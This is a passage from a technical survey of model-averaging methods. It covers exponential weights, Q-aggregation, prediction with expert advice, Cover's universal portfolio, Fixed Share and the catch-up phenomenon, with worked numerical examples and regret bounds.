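Exponential weights concentrate on one model, so the natural benchmark for them is the single-model rate, (ln K)/n. A method that always chooses one model cannot reach this rate. Audibert proved in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* (2007) that no such method can guarantee an expected excess error of smaller order than √((ln K)/n). With K = 10 and n = 400, √((ln K)/n) is about 0.076, while (ln K)/n is about 0.006. An analyst who uses cross-validation to choose one model faces the same limit. She has to choose one even when two are nearly tied, while a mixture can give weight to both.

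Exponential weights do reach the single-model rate in expectation if the analyst averages them suitably. In the *progressive mixture rule*, she computes the weights after 0, 1, 2, and so on up to n observations, and then averages all n + 1 sets. Audibert gives the bound

$$\text{expected excess error} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta\,(n+1)}.$$

For squared error with outcomes in an interval of length b, he uses a learning rate of η = 1/(2b²). In the proof, he tests each set of weights on the next observation, which was not used to compute them. Because squared error is convex, the averaged forecast has an expected error no higher than the average of the expected errors from the separate sets of weights.

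Whether the extra averaging was necessary remained open until *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026). It proved that ordinary exponential weights satisfy the same bound if η is at most 1/(4b²) and both outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and b. Their proof uses n + 1 observations and leaves out each in turn. Leaving out an observation shifts weight toward the models that predicted it badly. If η is low enough, the shifted mixture's loss on that observation is still no higher than the average of the models' losses under the original weights. Summed over the observations, the mixture's losses are therefore at most the weighted average of the models' total losses, which by the variational bound exceeds the lowest total by at most (ln K)/η.

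If the learning rate η is too high, the method behaves like choosing one model, and if η goes to zero as n grows, too much weight can stay on a large number of poor models. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (Dai, Rigollet and Zhang, 2012) cites a guarantee for fixed predictors and normal noise that requires η to be at most 1/(4σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The guarantee doesn't cover standard BMA, because Bayes' rule for normal models with the correct noise variance has a rate of 1/(2σ²), twice the limit.

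### Unlucky samples

All these guarantees concern an average over possible data sets. *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) uses two models to show how much worse the result can be on a single data set. In the example, the outcome is always 0, and on each observation a slightly unfair coin decides which model wrongly predicts 1 while the other predicts 0. Model A is wrong with probability 1/2 − 1/√n and model B with probability 1/2 + 1/√n.

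With n = 400, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. Model B makes on average 40 more mistakes than model A, with a standard deviation of 20, so B looks better in about 2% of samples. If A has weight w, the squared error of the mixture exceeds that of A by

$$(1-w)(0.1-w).$$

The mixture is therefore worse than A alone only if B has more than 0.9 of the weight. With η = 1/4, the highest rate Høgsgaard and colleagues allow for b = 1, B gets that much weight when it makes at least ten fewer mistakes than A, which happens in about 0.7% of samples. If B makes 20 fewer mistakes, it gets 99.3% of the weight and the excess error is 0.093, more than 50 times (ln 2)/400.

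These failures do not show up in the expected error because the excess is negative whenever w lies between 0.1 and 1, and these gains outweigh the losses. In this example, the mixture's expected error is about 0.01 below A's. At high learning rates, however, w is usually close to 0 or 1, so there are too few such gains to offset the losses. Lecué and Mendelson proved that the expected excess can then also be of order 1/√n.

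Their result for single samples also covers lower learning rates. For any rate above roughly (ln n)/√n, the excess is at least of order 1/√n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues used another list to rule out the remaining rates. Dai and colleagues proved a similar result for fixed predictors, where the excess is at least σ²/(4√n) with a probability of at least 7%.

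Adding more models can make this worse. Lecué and Mendelson constructed a case with roughly √n models, up to logarithmic factors, in which a model that is worse than the best one by order 1/√n gets nearly all the weight in *most* samples if the learning rate is high enough. With so many slightly inferior models, one of them usually fits the sample best by chance.

In all these cases the gap between the models is small compared with the variation in their loss differences. In the two-model example, the gap Δ is 2/√n and the variance σ² of the loss difference is close to 1. A reliable lead needs 4σ²/Δ² observations, which is about n, so the example is equally hard at every sample size. Exponential weights reach the single-model rate with high probability under the *Bernstein condition*, which requires the average squared loss difference to be at most a fixed multiple of the gap. For squared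 error, this condition holds, for example, when the true regression function is on the list.

The progressive mixture rule, which averages the sets of weights, does not solve the problem. In Audibert's counterexample, the lead of the better of two forecasts follows a random walk with a slight upward drift. Occasionally the better forecast falls behind early and stays behind, so nearly all the sets of weights, and therefore their average, favour the worse one. The excess error is then of order √((ln n)/n). The probability of this falls only as a negative power of n. A method that reliably achieved the single-model rate would have an excess error of order (ln n)/n at the same failure probability.

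### Scoring the average as well

Choosing weights by least squares, as in stacking, prevents this kind of failure but can cause another. Dai and colleagues give an example with n = 900 in which the true function is zero everywhere. Their list has 35 models, made up of the true one and two false ones for each of 17 points. The two false models predict 30σ and −30σ at their point and zero everywhere else. Least squares gives the false models small weights that reproduce the noise at all 17 points, so the combination has an average error of 17σ²/900, or 0.019σ². The single-model rate would be (ln 35)/900, or 0.004. Exponential weights do very well here, because each false model's accumulated squared error is about 900σ² higher than the true model's.

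Audibert proposed a first fix, the *star algorithm*. The analyst finds the model with the lowest squared error on the data, then considers only mixtures of that model with one other. The best of these mixtures reaches the single-model rate with high probability, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a learning rate.

Dai and colleagues developed a different repair, *Q-aggregation*, from an earlier method of Rigollet's. With $L_k$ for the total squared error of model k, the weights minimise

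$$(1-\nu)\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(Y_i - \sum_k w_k f_k(x_i)\Big)^2 + \nu \sum_k w_k L_k + \beta \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{\pi_k}.$$

With ν = 1 this gives exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/β. With ν = 0 and no divergence term, it gives least-squares weights. In between, the objective includes both the average of the losses and the loss of the average. For ν = 1/2, β = 4σ² and equal prior weights, the excess error over the best model is at most

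$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant is not small. With K = 10, n = 400 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.069σ².

The extra term works because the squared error of an average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the models' predictions around their average. Q-aggregation therefore favors spreading weight across models that disagree. In the earlier sample, where model B makes 20 fewer mistakes than model A, Q-aggregation with ν = 1/2 and no divergence term gives A a weight of 0.45 and B a weight of 0.55. The expected squared error of this combination is 0.26, compared with 0.45 for A alone and 0.54 for exponential weights with η = 1/4.

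Q-aggregation is still a compromise between the two targets. Suppose the point forecasts 3 and 4 are combined to predict a value from N(3.4, 1). Exponential weights eventually give the forecast 4 no weight, which leaves a squared error of 0.16, not counting noise. Least squares eventually gives it the best weight, 0.4, which reduces that error to 0. Q-aggregation with ν = 1/2 eventually gives it a weight of 0.3, which leaves an error of 0.01.

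Q-aggregation also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Bayesian Model Averaging with Exponentiated Least Squares Loss* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2014) starts from ordinary posterior weights for normal models but replaces the posterior mean with the forecast that minimises the expected exponential of the squared error. That loss penalises large errors very heavily. This forecast is identical to that of Q-aggregation. The guarantee requires the analyst to assume a noise variance at least twice the true one.

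### Other losses and uncertainty about the weights

*Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) attributes the fast rates to the strong convexity of squared error, which means that the curvature of squared error never falls below some positive number. If the loss is linear, no method can guarantee an excess of smaller order than √((ln K)/n).

Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, consider losses that penalise forecasts that are too low and too high differently. With p equal to 1 or 2, the loss is

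$$\tau\,|y-\hat y|^p \;\text{ if } y > \hat y, \qquad (1-\tau)\,|y-\hat y|^p \;\text{ otherwise}.$$

With τ = 0.7, a forecast that is too low incurs 2.3 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study that estimated this value of τ for the Japanese government's forecasts of economic growth. They choose convex weights by cross-validation under the same loss. If every model is wrong, the ratio of the resulting excess loss to that of the best convex combination goes to 1. If some models are correct, their combined weight goes to 1. But these results are asymptotic, so they do not show how many observations are needed before the gain from combining exceeds the error from estimating the weights. For p = 1 the loss consists of two straight lines, so a fast rate cannot be derived from strong convexity.

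An analyst may also want to know how precisely the data determine her weights. Ordinary confidence intervals can fail because a best weight is often exactly zero, and its estimate cannot be negative. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, avoid this problem by testing each possible weight vector separately. If a vector is optimal, shifting a little weight between two models with positive weight leaves the expected loss unchanged to first order, and shifting weight to a model with none cannot reduce it. The test measures how far the data depart from these conditions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the data. The vectors that pass form the confidence set, which is valid in large samples even if some of the best weights are zero.

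Suppose we combine the forecasts 3 and 4, and 100 observations have a mean of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated weight on the forecast 4 is 0.05, with a 95% confidence set from 0 to about 0.25. Because the set includes 0, we cannot rule out that the forecast 3 alone is best.

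## Proofs without a data-generating process: prediction with expert advice

The bounds for stacking and Q-aggregation assume that the observations are independent draws from a single process, which is true of few economic or weather records. Researchers who study *prediction with expert advice* prove bounds without this assumption, and their bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes. An expert here is any source of forecasts, such as a person, a fixed distribution or a model that re-estimates its parameters every day.

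*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2018) describes the problem as a repeated game. In each round, K experts announce their forecasts, the forecaster combines them into her own, and the environment reveals the outcome, which determines everyone's loss. The environment may be an adversary who knows her method and picks the outcomes that hurt her most. She can't guarantee a low loss against such an adversary, because he can make every expert predict badly. But she can limit her regret, which is her total loss minus that of a benchmark, usually the expert who turns out to have the lowest total loss.

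### Bayes' rule against the best expert

Under log loss, BMA has a very small regret against the best expert, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability that expert k gave to the outcome of round t, and let $w_{t,k}$ be the expert's weight before that round. The forecaster gives the outcome a probability of $M_t = \sum_k w_{t,k}\,p_{t,k}$, and Bayes' rule then changes the weight to $w_{t+1,k} = w_{t,k}\,p_{t,k}/M_t$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

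$$-\ln M_t - (-\ln p_{t,k}) = \ln \frac{w_{t+1,k}}{w_{t,k}}.$$

The left-hand side is the forecaster's loss minus the expert's loss in round t. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate weights cancel, so after T rounds

$$\text{regret against expert } k = \ln\frac{w_{T+1,k}}{\pi_k} \le \ln\frac{1}{\pi_k}.$$

With equal prior weights, this is at most ln K. For eight experts, the total is at most 2.08 nats, regardless of the number of rounds.

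This guarantee holds because the weights can concentrate on the best expert. The forecaster does worse than expert k only in rounds that raise that expert's weight, and a weight cannot rise above 1. Once the best expert has 99% of the weight, the forecaster's regret relative to that expert can grow by only another 0.01 nats. With fixed equal weights, regret has no such limit, as in the example of N(3,1) and N(4,1) when one of them was true.

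Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, point out that the result is an equality, so it also limits how well BMA can do. With equal prior weights, the best expert's final weight is at least 1/K, so the regret lies between 0 and ln K. BMA can therefore never have a lower total log loss than the best expert in hindsight. This is consistent with the hypercompression that Grünwald and van Ommen observed, because their average beat the element that was best in expectation, but other elements fitted the actual data better than the average did.

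*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) uses a theorem of Imre Csiszár's to give another argument for Bayesian averages. If a forecaster's probabilities for the whole series are not a mixture of the candidates' probabilities, some mixture is closer in KL divergence to *every* candidate than the forecaster's probabilities are, so it predicts better on average whichever candidate generates the data. This applies to a forecaster who always uses the parameter values that have fitted best so far. "Mixture" here means the same as in Minka's formula for BMA, where one candidate generates the entire series. The theorem does not favour BMA over a convex combination when all the candidates are false.

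Because ln K grows so slowly, a forecaster can use a very long list. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) uses this to compete with an infinite class, the densities that only rise or only fall. It applies exponential weights to a finite list of approximations to these densities. A finer list approximates the best density more closely but has a larger ln K. When the list is chosen to balance the two, the total loss from approximation and ln K are both of order √(n ln n) after n observations, so the regret per observation goes to zero.

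### Mixable losses

For a general loss ℓ, let $f_{t,k}$ be expert k's forecast and multiply its weight after each round by $e^{-\eta\,\ell(f_{t,k},\,y_t)}$. The role of $-\ln M_t$ then passes to the *mix loss*,

$$m_t(y) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(f_{t,k},\,y)}.$$

The same cancellation shows that the mix losses add up to at most the best expert's total loss plus (ln K)/η. Under log loss with η = 1, the mix loss is exactly the loss of the averaged forecast. Under other losses it is only a target, and the forecaster needs a forecast that meets it whatever happens. A loss is *η-mixable* if there is always a forecast f with

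$$\ell(f, y) \le m_t(y) \quad \text{for every outcome } y.$$

Vladimir Vovk's *aggregating algorithm* finds such a forecast in each round, so its regret is at most (ln K)/η. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) cites Vovk's converse result that a regret bound can stay constant as the number of rounds grows only if the loss is mixable. The paper generalises the algorithm by replacing the KL divergence in the variational form of exponential weights with other measures of distance. The regret bound is then the distance from the prior weights to the weights that put everything on the best expert. With KL divergence and equal prior weights, that distance is ln K.

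The weighted average of the experts' forecasts meets the target whenever the loss is *η-exp-concave*, meaning that $e^{-\eta\,\ell(f,y)}$ is concave in the forecast f. Every exp-concave loss is mixable at the same rate, but some losses are mixable at a higher rate than the one at which they are exp-concave.

Squared error for yes-or-no events is one of them. According to V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, it is mixable for η up to 2 but exp-concave only for η up to 1/2. Take one expert with a weight of 0.9 who says that rain is impossible, and another with a weight of 0.1 who says that it is certain. The weighted average is 0.1. If it rains, this forecast has a loss of 0.81. The mix loss is 0.87 at η = 1/2, so the average meets that target, but at η = 2 the mix loss is 0.75 and the average misses it. The aggregating algorithm instead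 computes

$$f = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta f_k^2}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta(1-f_k)^2}},$$

which is 0.146 here. Its loss is 0.73 if it rains and 0.02 if it does not, and the corresponding targets are 0.75 and 0.05. By moving a little towards the middle, the forecaster can use a learning rate four times as high and get a bound a quarter as large.

The choice between the two algorithms matters less in practice than these bounds suggest. Kamalaruban, Williamson and Zhang (2018), in *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses*, compared several ways of turning the mix loss into a forecast and found that their actual regrets differed little. They also proved that, for yes-or-no events, any mixable proper loss becomes exp-concave at the same rate if the forecaster averages a suitable transformation of the probabilities instead of the probabilities.

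V'yugin and Trunov extend the method to forecasts of whole distributions. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which is the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at most u, integrated over all thresholds u. Each threshold defines a yes-or-no event, so the forecaster can apply the formula above at each one. For outcomes between a and b, the regret is at most (b − a)(ln K)/2.

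Absolute error is convex but not mixable. For any convex loss between 0 and 1, the weighted average can exceed the mix loss by at most η/8 in a round, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best rate, $\eta = \sqrt{8(\ln K)/T}$, gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$. A forecaster who does not know T in advance can lower the rate over time. With $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$, György and colleagues give a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ that holds at every T. Like the fixed rates of order 1/√n discussed earlier, this decreasing rate slows concentration but does not stop it.

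| Loss and forecast | η | Bound on regret against the best expert | K = 8, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, weighted average | 1 | ln K | 2.08 |
| Binary squared error, aggregating algorithm | 2 | (ln K)/2 | 1.04 |
| Binary squared error, weighted average | 1/2 | 2 ln K | 4.16 |
| Any convex loss between 0 and 1, weighted average | 0.13 | √((T/2) ln K) | 32.2 |

### A harder benchmark

All of these guarantees compare the forecaster with a single expert. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) uses a more demanding benchmark, the fixed convex combination of experts with the lowest total log loss in hindsight. Each expert is itself a convex combination with all the weight on that expert, so regret against this benchmark is at least as high as regret against the best expert.

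The regret of ordinary exponential weights against a fixed mixture of experts can grow linearly in T. Suppose expert A gives the outcome a probability of 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds, while expert B does the reverse. An equal mixture always gives the outcome a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.69 nats a round. BMA starts with equal weights, so it also loses 0.69 nats in the first round. It then gives A a weight of 0.9, just before A's bad round. The combined forecast gives the next outcome a probability of only 0.18 and loses 1.71 nats. The weights then return to one half each, and the cycle repeats. BMA averages a loss of 1.20 nats a round, the same as either expert, so its regret against the best expert is zero after every even round, but its regret against the equal mixture is 511 nats after 1,000 rounds.

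The weights in this example never settle on one expert. They are wrong because Bayes' rule weights each expert by its own loss, while the mixture is useful because the two experts' losses offset each other. A lower learning rate would help here by keeping the weights closer to one half. It would not help for long with the two normal forecasters when the truth is N(3.4,1), since any constant rate eventually moves the weight onto N(3,1). More generally, BMA with equal prior weights never beats the best expert, so if a combination beats that expert by G nats a round, BMA's regret against the combination over T rounds is at least GT.

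Orseau and colleagues do not count this as a failure of Bayesian reasoning, because the convex combinations are not on the list. A defender of BMA could give the same reason in the case of Minka's circles.

### Exponentiating a different slope

In *exponentiated gradient*, which Helmbold and colleagues applied to portfolios in 1998, the forecaster still multiplies each weight by an exponential, but a different quantity goes into the exponent. The mixture's loss is $-\ln\sum_k w_k\,p_{t,k}$. Its slope with respect to the weight of expert k is $-p_{t,k}/M_t$, and the update is

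$$w_{t+1,k} \propto w_{t,k}\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{p_{t,k}}{M_t}\right).$$

Waxman and colleagues show that BMA is the same algorithm, with a learning rate of 1, applied to the average of the experts' losses, $\sum_k w_k(-\ln p_{t,k})$. The slope of that average with respect to $w_k$ is expert k's loss, whatever the other experts forecast.

When N(3,1) has nearly all the weight in the example with two normal forecasters, $p_{t,k}/M_t$ averages about 1 for N(3,1) and 1.49 for N(4,1). Exponentiated gradient therefore raises the weight of N(4,1), although N(4,1) has the higher expected loss and Bayes' rule would lower its weight. At weights of 0.618 and 0.382, the average ratio is 1 for both forecasters, so the update no longer favors either one. By the expected-ratio test, these are the weights of the best mixture, and with a small learning rate the weights fluctuate around them. Concentration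 therefore depends on whether the forecaster exponentiates the experts' separate losses or the slope of the mixture's loss, not on exponentiation itself.

Exponentiated gradient needs little computation, but it can be unstable. Its regret against the best combination is at most

$$C\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K},$$

where C is the largest value that $p_{t,k}/M_t$ takes in any round. This ratio becomes enormous when an expert with a tiny weight is suddenly right and the others are badly wrong. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.001 gives the outcome a probability of 0.9, and all the others give it 0.001. The ratio is 474. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update multiplies the expert's weight by about $e^{47}$ before rescaling, so a single round gives it practically all the weight.

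Orseau and colleagues used this to prove that the method can fail. They take two experts who each put all their probability on one outcome and always disagree. One is wrong throughout the first half of the game, and after that they take turns being right. At high learning rates the weights swing sharply and the regret is very large, while at very low rates the forecaster hardly learns. For every learning rate, some sequence of this kind makes the regret grow almost linearly in T.

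### Cover's universal portfolio

Thomas Cover solved the problem in 1991, in the language of investment. An investor divides her wealth among K stocks and trades every day to restore the same proportions w. If $x_{t,k}$ is the factor by which stock k's price changes on day t, each dollar grows to

$$W_T(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} w_k\,x_{t,k}.$$

If we replace the price factors with the experts' probabilities $p_{t,k}$, this product becomes the probability that a fixed convex combination gives to the whole series, and its logarithm is minus the combination's total log loss. Waxman and colleagues point out that choosing the weights of a linear pool round by round is therefore the same problem as choosing a portfolio.

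Cover's *universal portfolio* spreads the initial wealth over every possible set of proportions, according to a prior density g, and leaves each part to grow. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025), which uses the method to test whether software leaks personal data, writes out the case of two assets. The proportion held in an asset is the average over all fixed proportions, weighted by the prior and by the wealth that each has earned so far:

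$$w_t = \frac{\int w\,W_{t-1}(w)\,g(w)\,dw}{\int W_{t-1}(w)\,g(w)\,dw}.$$

This is the mean of the posterior over mixture weights that Minka recommended. The universal portfolio thus applies Bayes' rule to every convex combination of the experts, rather than only to the individual experts.

The list is now infinite, so the bound of ln K no longer applies, but a similar proof works. Let $w^*$ be the best combination in hindsight, and consider all combinations of the form $(1-\alpha)w^* + \alpha z$, where z is any set of weights and α = 1/(T + 1). In each round, these combinations give the outcome at least 1 − α times the probability that $w^*$ gave it. Over T rounds they lose at most $T\ln(1+1/T)$, which is less than 1 nat, relative to $w^*$. Under a uniform prior they have a total prior weight of $\alpha^{K-1}$. The regret is therefore at most

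$$(K-1)\ln(T+1) + 1.$$

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses a better prior for two assets, the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With this prior and its equivalent for longer lists, Cover and Erik Ordentlich halved the main term. Their bound is

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\ln(T+1) + \ln 2,$$

and no method can improve on its main term in the worst case. The rate agrees with the cost of estimating weights from independent data. That cost was (K − 1)/(2n) nats on the forecast made after n observations, and adding it up over T forecasts gives about ((K − 1)/2) ln T. Against an adversary the forecaster pays the same price, apart from a constant.

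If N(3.4,1) generates the data, the best mixture of N(3,1) and N(4,1) gains an expected 0.069 nats a round over N(3,1) alone, or 69 nats in 1,000 rounds. Learning the weight adds at most 4.1 nats to the loss over those rounds. The expected gain overtakes the bound on this added loss after about 37 rounds. With all eight normal forecasters on the list, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises to 25 nats, still well below 69. If N(3,1) generates the data instead, mixing gains nothing, and the forecaster could lose up to 4.1 nats relative to N(3,1), compared with up to 0.69 under BMA.

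| Two experts, T = 1,000 | Largest regret against the best expert | Largest regret against the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.69 nats | grows linearly; 511 nats in the alternating example |
| Universal portfolio | 4.1 nats | 4.1 nats |

A forecaster can have lower regret against some combinations by giving them more prior weight. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) considers a gambler who bets on numbers in a fixed range and compares her wealth with that of the best constant bet in hindsight. The gambler's prior over bets, adapted from one of Herbert Robbins's, rises steeply near zero. If the bets are fair, the best constant bet is close to zero, and the regret is eventually of order ln ln n with probability 1. The worst-case regret is still of order ln n. For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.9 and ln ln n is 1.9, though constants also matter at this size.

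### Faster ways to learn the weights

The universal portfolio requires an integral over all possible weights in every round. This is easy with two experts but slow with dozens, even using sampling methods. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. *Online Newton step* uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. VB-FTRL (2025) matches the universal portfolio's rate by solving an explicit optimisation problem in each round. AdaMix+DONS (2022) has a somewhat worse rate, but its computation per round grows only slowly over time. The table omits constant factors, and G is a bound on the slope of the loss.

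| Method | Regret against the best combination | Computation per round | Requires a bound on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | K ln T | integral over all weights | No |
| VB-FTRL | K ln T | K²T | No |
| AdaMix+DONS | K² (ln T)⁵ | K³ (ln T)² | No |
| Online Newton step | GK ln T | K³ | Yes |
| Exponentiated gradient | G√(T ln K) | K | Yes |
| Soft-Bayes | √(KT ln K) | K | No |

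*Soft-Bayes*, the method of Orseau and colleagues, is the simplest that needs no bound on the slope. Its update is

$$w_{t+1,k} = (1-\eta)\,w_{t,k} + \eta\,\frac{w_{t,k}\,p_{t,k}}{M_t}.$$

The last fraction is the weight that Bayes' rule would give, so the forecaster moves only a fraction η of the way towards it, or all the way if η = 1. Soft-Bayes differs from ordinary exponential weights with a low learning rate. If an expert gives the outcome a probability of zero, exponential weights remove that expert for good at any learning rate, but Soft-Bayes takes away only a fraction η of its weight. In the earlier exponentiated gradient example, with the same η of 0.1, Soft-Bayes raises the expert's weight from 0.001 to 0.048, while exponentiated gradient raises it to almost 1.

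The slow updates also keep Soft-Bayes from settling on one expert. The weights stop drifting where the average of $p_{t,k}/M_t$ is 1 for every expert that has weight, which is again the condition for the best mixture. With a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the regret against any fixed combination is at most

$$2\sqrt{KT\ln K} + \ln K.$$

For two experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 75 nats, more than the 69 nats gained by mixing the two normal forecasters. Soft-Bayes may do much better than its worst case on such data, but the bound does not guarantee any improvement over N(3,1) until about 1,200 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 236 nats and the gain is 690. A guarantee of order √T makes the average regret go to zero, but it is far weaker than one of order ln T when the gain from mixing is small.

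Waxman and colleagues propose a hybrid for a forecaster who does not know whether mixing will help. She runs BMA alongside an online method for learning mixture weights, treats the two as experts, and averages their forecasts with weights updated by Bayes' rule. Her total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above that of the better of the two. With eight models, her regret against the best model is at most ln 8 + ln 2, or 2.77 nats. Concentration is useful in this outer average because the aim is to choose between two complete strategies.

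These results depend on the pool being linear. Forecasters sometimes use a *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that an adversary can defeat any method of learning the weights of such a pool under log loss. If two equally weighted experts give an outcome probabilities of $e^{-100}$ and 1/2, and the outcome occurs, a linear pool loses 1.4 nats and a logarithmic pool loses 50. One such round can leave the forecaster with more regret than later rounds can make up. The paper proves a bound on the expected regret, of order √T ln T, by assuming that the experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which an expert gives a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time.

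The difficulty does not arise with a bounded score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each proper score with its own kind of pool and proves that the score is then concave in the weights. Simple gradient steps achieve regret of order √T against the best fixed weights. The linear pool matches the quadratic score, a form of squared error for probabilities.

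### When the best expert changes

A fixed benchmark is weak if the experts' ranking changes during the game. BMA can take very long to shift weight to a model that has started to predict best, because that model must first make up its whole accumulated deficit. This happened with the regression model in Geweke and Amisano's record.

*Fixed Share*, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, adds one step to exponential weights. After the usual update has produced weights $\hat w_{t+1,k}$, the forecaster redistributes a small fraction α equally:

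$$w_{t+1,k} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat w_{t+1,k} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

No weight can fall below α/K, which limits how much a model must gain to catch up with the leader. With three models and α = 0.05, the lowest possible weight is 0.017. A model with that weight must gain about 4 nats on the leader to match its weight. At the regression model's advantage of 0.33 nats per quarter, this would take about three years.

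Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, explain why this simple step works. Fixed Share is equivalent to exponential weights on a vast list of *compound experts*, each of which follows one expert for a while, then another, and so on. The prior says that the compound expert draws a new expert at random with probability α in each round and otherwise keeps the same one. With eight experts and 1,000 rounds, there are about 450 billion compound experts with exactly three switches. Their logarithm is only 26.8, so Bayes' rule with equal weights on all of them would have a regret of at most 26.8 nats against the best. Fixed Share needs to store only eight weights. Under log loss its regret against a compound expert with m switches is at most about

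$$\ln K + m\ln\frac{K}{\alpha} + \alpha T.$$

With α = 0.003, this is about 29 nats for three switches.

*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a regret of order m ln(KT) for any mixable loss and of order √(Tm ln(KT)) for bounded losses in general. György and colleagues note that when the loss is exp-concave, no method can do better than order (m + 1) ln T against every sequence. The forecaster does not have to know the number of switches, since she can let α shrink over time, though this raises the regret somewhat.

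If the same few experts keep returning to the lead, the forecaster can do better than Fixed Share, which incurs about ln K of regret to identify the new leader at every switch, even if that expert has led before. Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth developed a method that also favours experts that had a high weight in the past, so it incurs the ln K only once for each distinct expert. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) states that the method's regret is of order m ln K + k for m distinct experts and k switches, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also extends the method to exp-concave losses over a continuous set of decisions by treating a fine grid of points as experts, but the number of points can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

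Sometimes the forecaster knows in advance when an expert is likely to do well. In V'yugin and Trunov's application to electricity demand, different experts specialise in different seasons and times of day. Each expert's forecast comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and an expert with zero confidence has no influence and keeps its weight. For a mixable loss, the forecaster's total excess loss over any expert, with each round counted in proportion to that expert's confidence, is at most (ln K)/η.

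The benchmark for Fixed Share still uses only one expert at a time. Zhang and colleagues use a convex combination that may change over time as the benchmark. They take the universal portfolio and, in round t, replace a fraction 1/t of its posterior over the weights with the uniform prior. If the best combination changes abruptly S times, the regret is of order K(S + 1) ln(KT), and the method needs no tuning.

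Gradual change is harder to track. Let P be the total movement of the best weights, so that a shift from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KTP), as it would be for a loss without the curvature of log loss. In their worst case, some experts' best weights switch between zero and a very small value. These switches add little to P, but under log loss an expert with a tiny weight can matter a great deal if it is the only one to give a rare outcome substantial probability. If all the weights stay well away from zero, the same algorithm achieves regret of order $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of experts.

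### The catch-up phenomenon

The best model can change even when the process that generates the data does not. A large model has many parameters to learn, so it often predicts worse than a small one at first and better later. Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij call the resulting effect on BMA the *catch-up phenomenon* in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2012).

Suppose a small model without free parameters loses 0.05 nats per observation relative to the truth, while a model with 20 parameters contains the truth. Estimating the 20 parameters adds about 10/n nats to the loss on the forecast made after n observations, so the large model predicts better from about n = 200. But its accumulated loss is by then about 43 nats higher than the small model's, and it stays higher until about n = 1,460. For more than 1,200 observations, BMA therefore gives most of its weight to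 the model that currently predicts worse. BMA's regret against the better single model is never more than ln 2, but a forecaster who switched models at n = 200 would have accumulated about 43 nats less loss than either model by n = 1,460.

Like Fixed Share, van Erven and colleagues' *switch distribution* is a Bayesian average over sequences of models, but its prior makes switches rarer as time passes. If the prior instead gave equal weight to every possible switching time up to 1,460 and to either order of the two models, having to find the right switch would add about 8 nats to the forecaster's total log loss, which would still be about 35 nats lower than with BMA.

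BMA and the BIC usually identify the true model eventually if it is on the list, but they can learn slowly when the truth is too complex for any finite model. The AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation predict well in that case, but they do not reliably settle on the true model when there is one. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the switch distribution has both advantages if we measure prediction by total loss over the series. It still follows one model at a time, so the guarantee does not include the gain from mixing two false models that err in opposite directions.

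## Weighting rules that score the combination and keep a prior

Stacking predicts well in large samples, but in small ones its weights can fit noise. Exponential weights start at the prior weights and move away only as evidence accumulates, but they usually end up concentrated on one model. Several researchers have tried to combine the advantages of both methods by keeping the prior and scoring the mixture as stacking does.

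### Moving the logarithm

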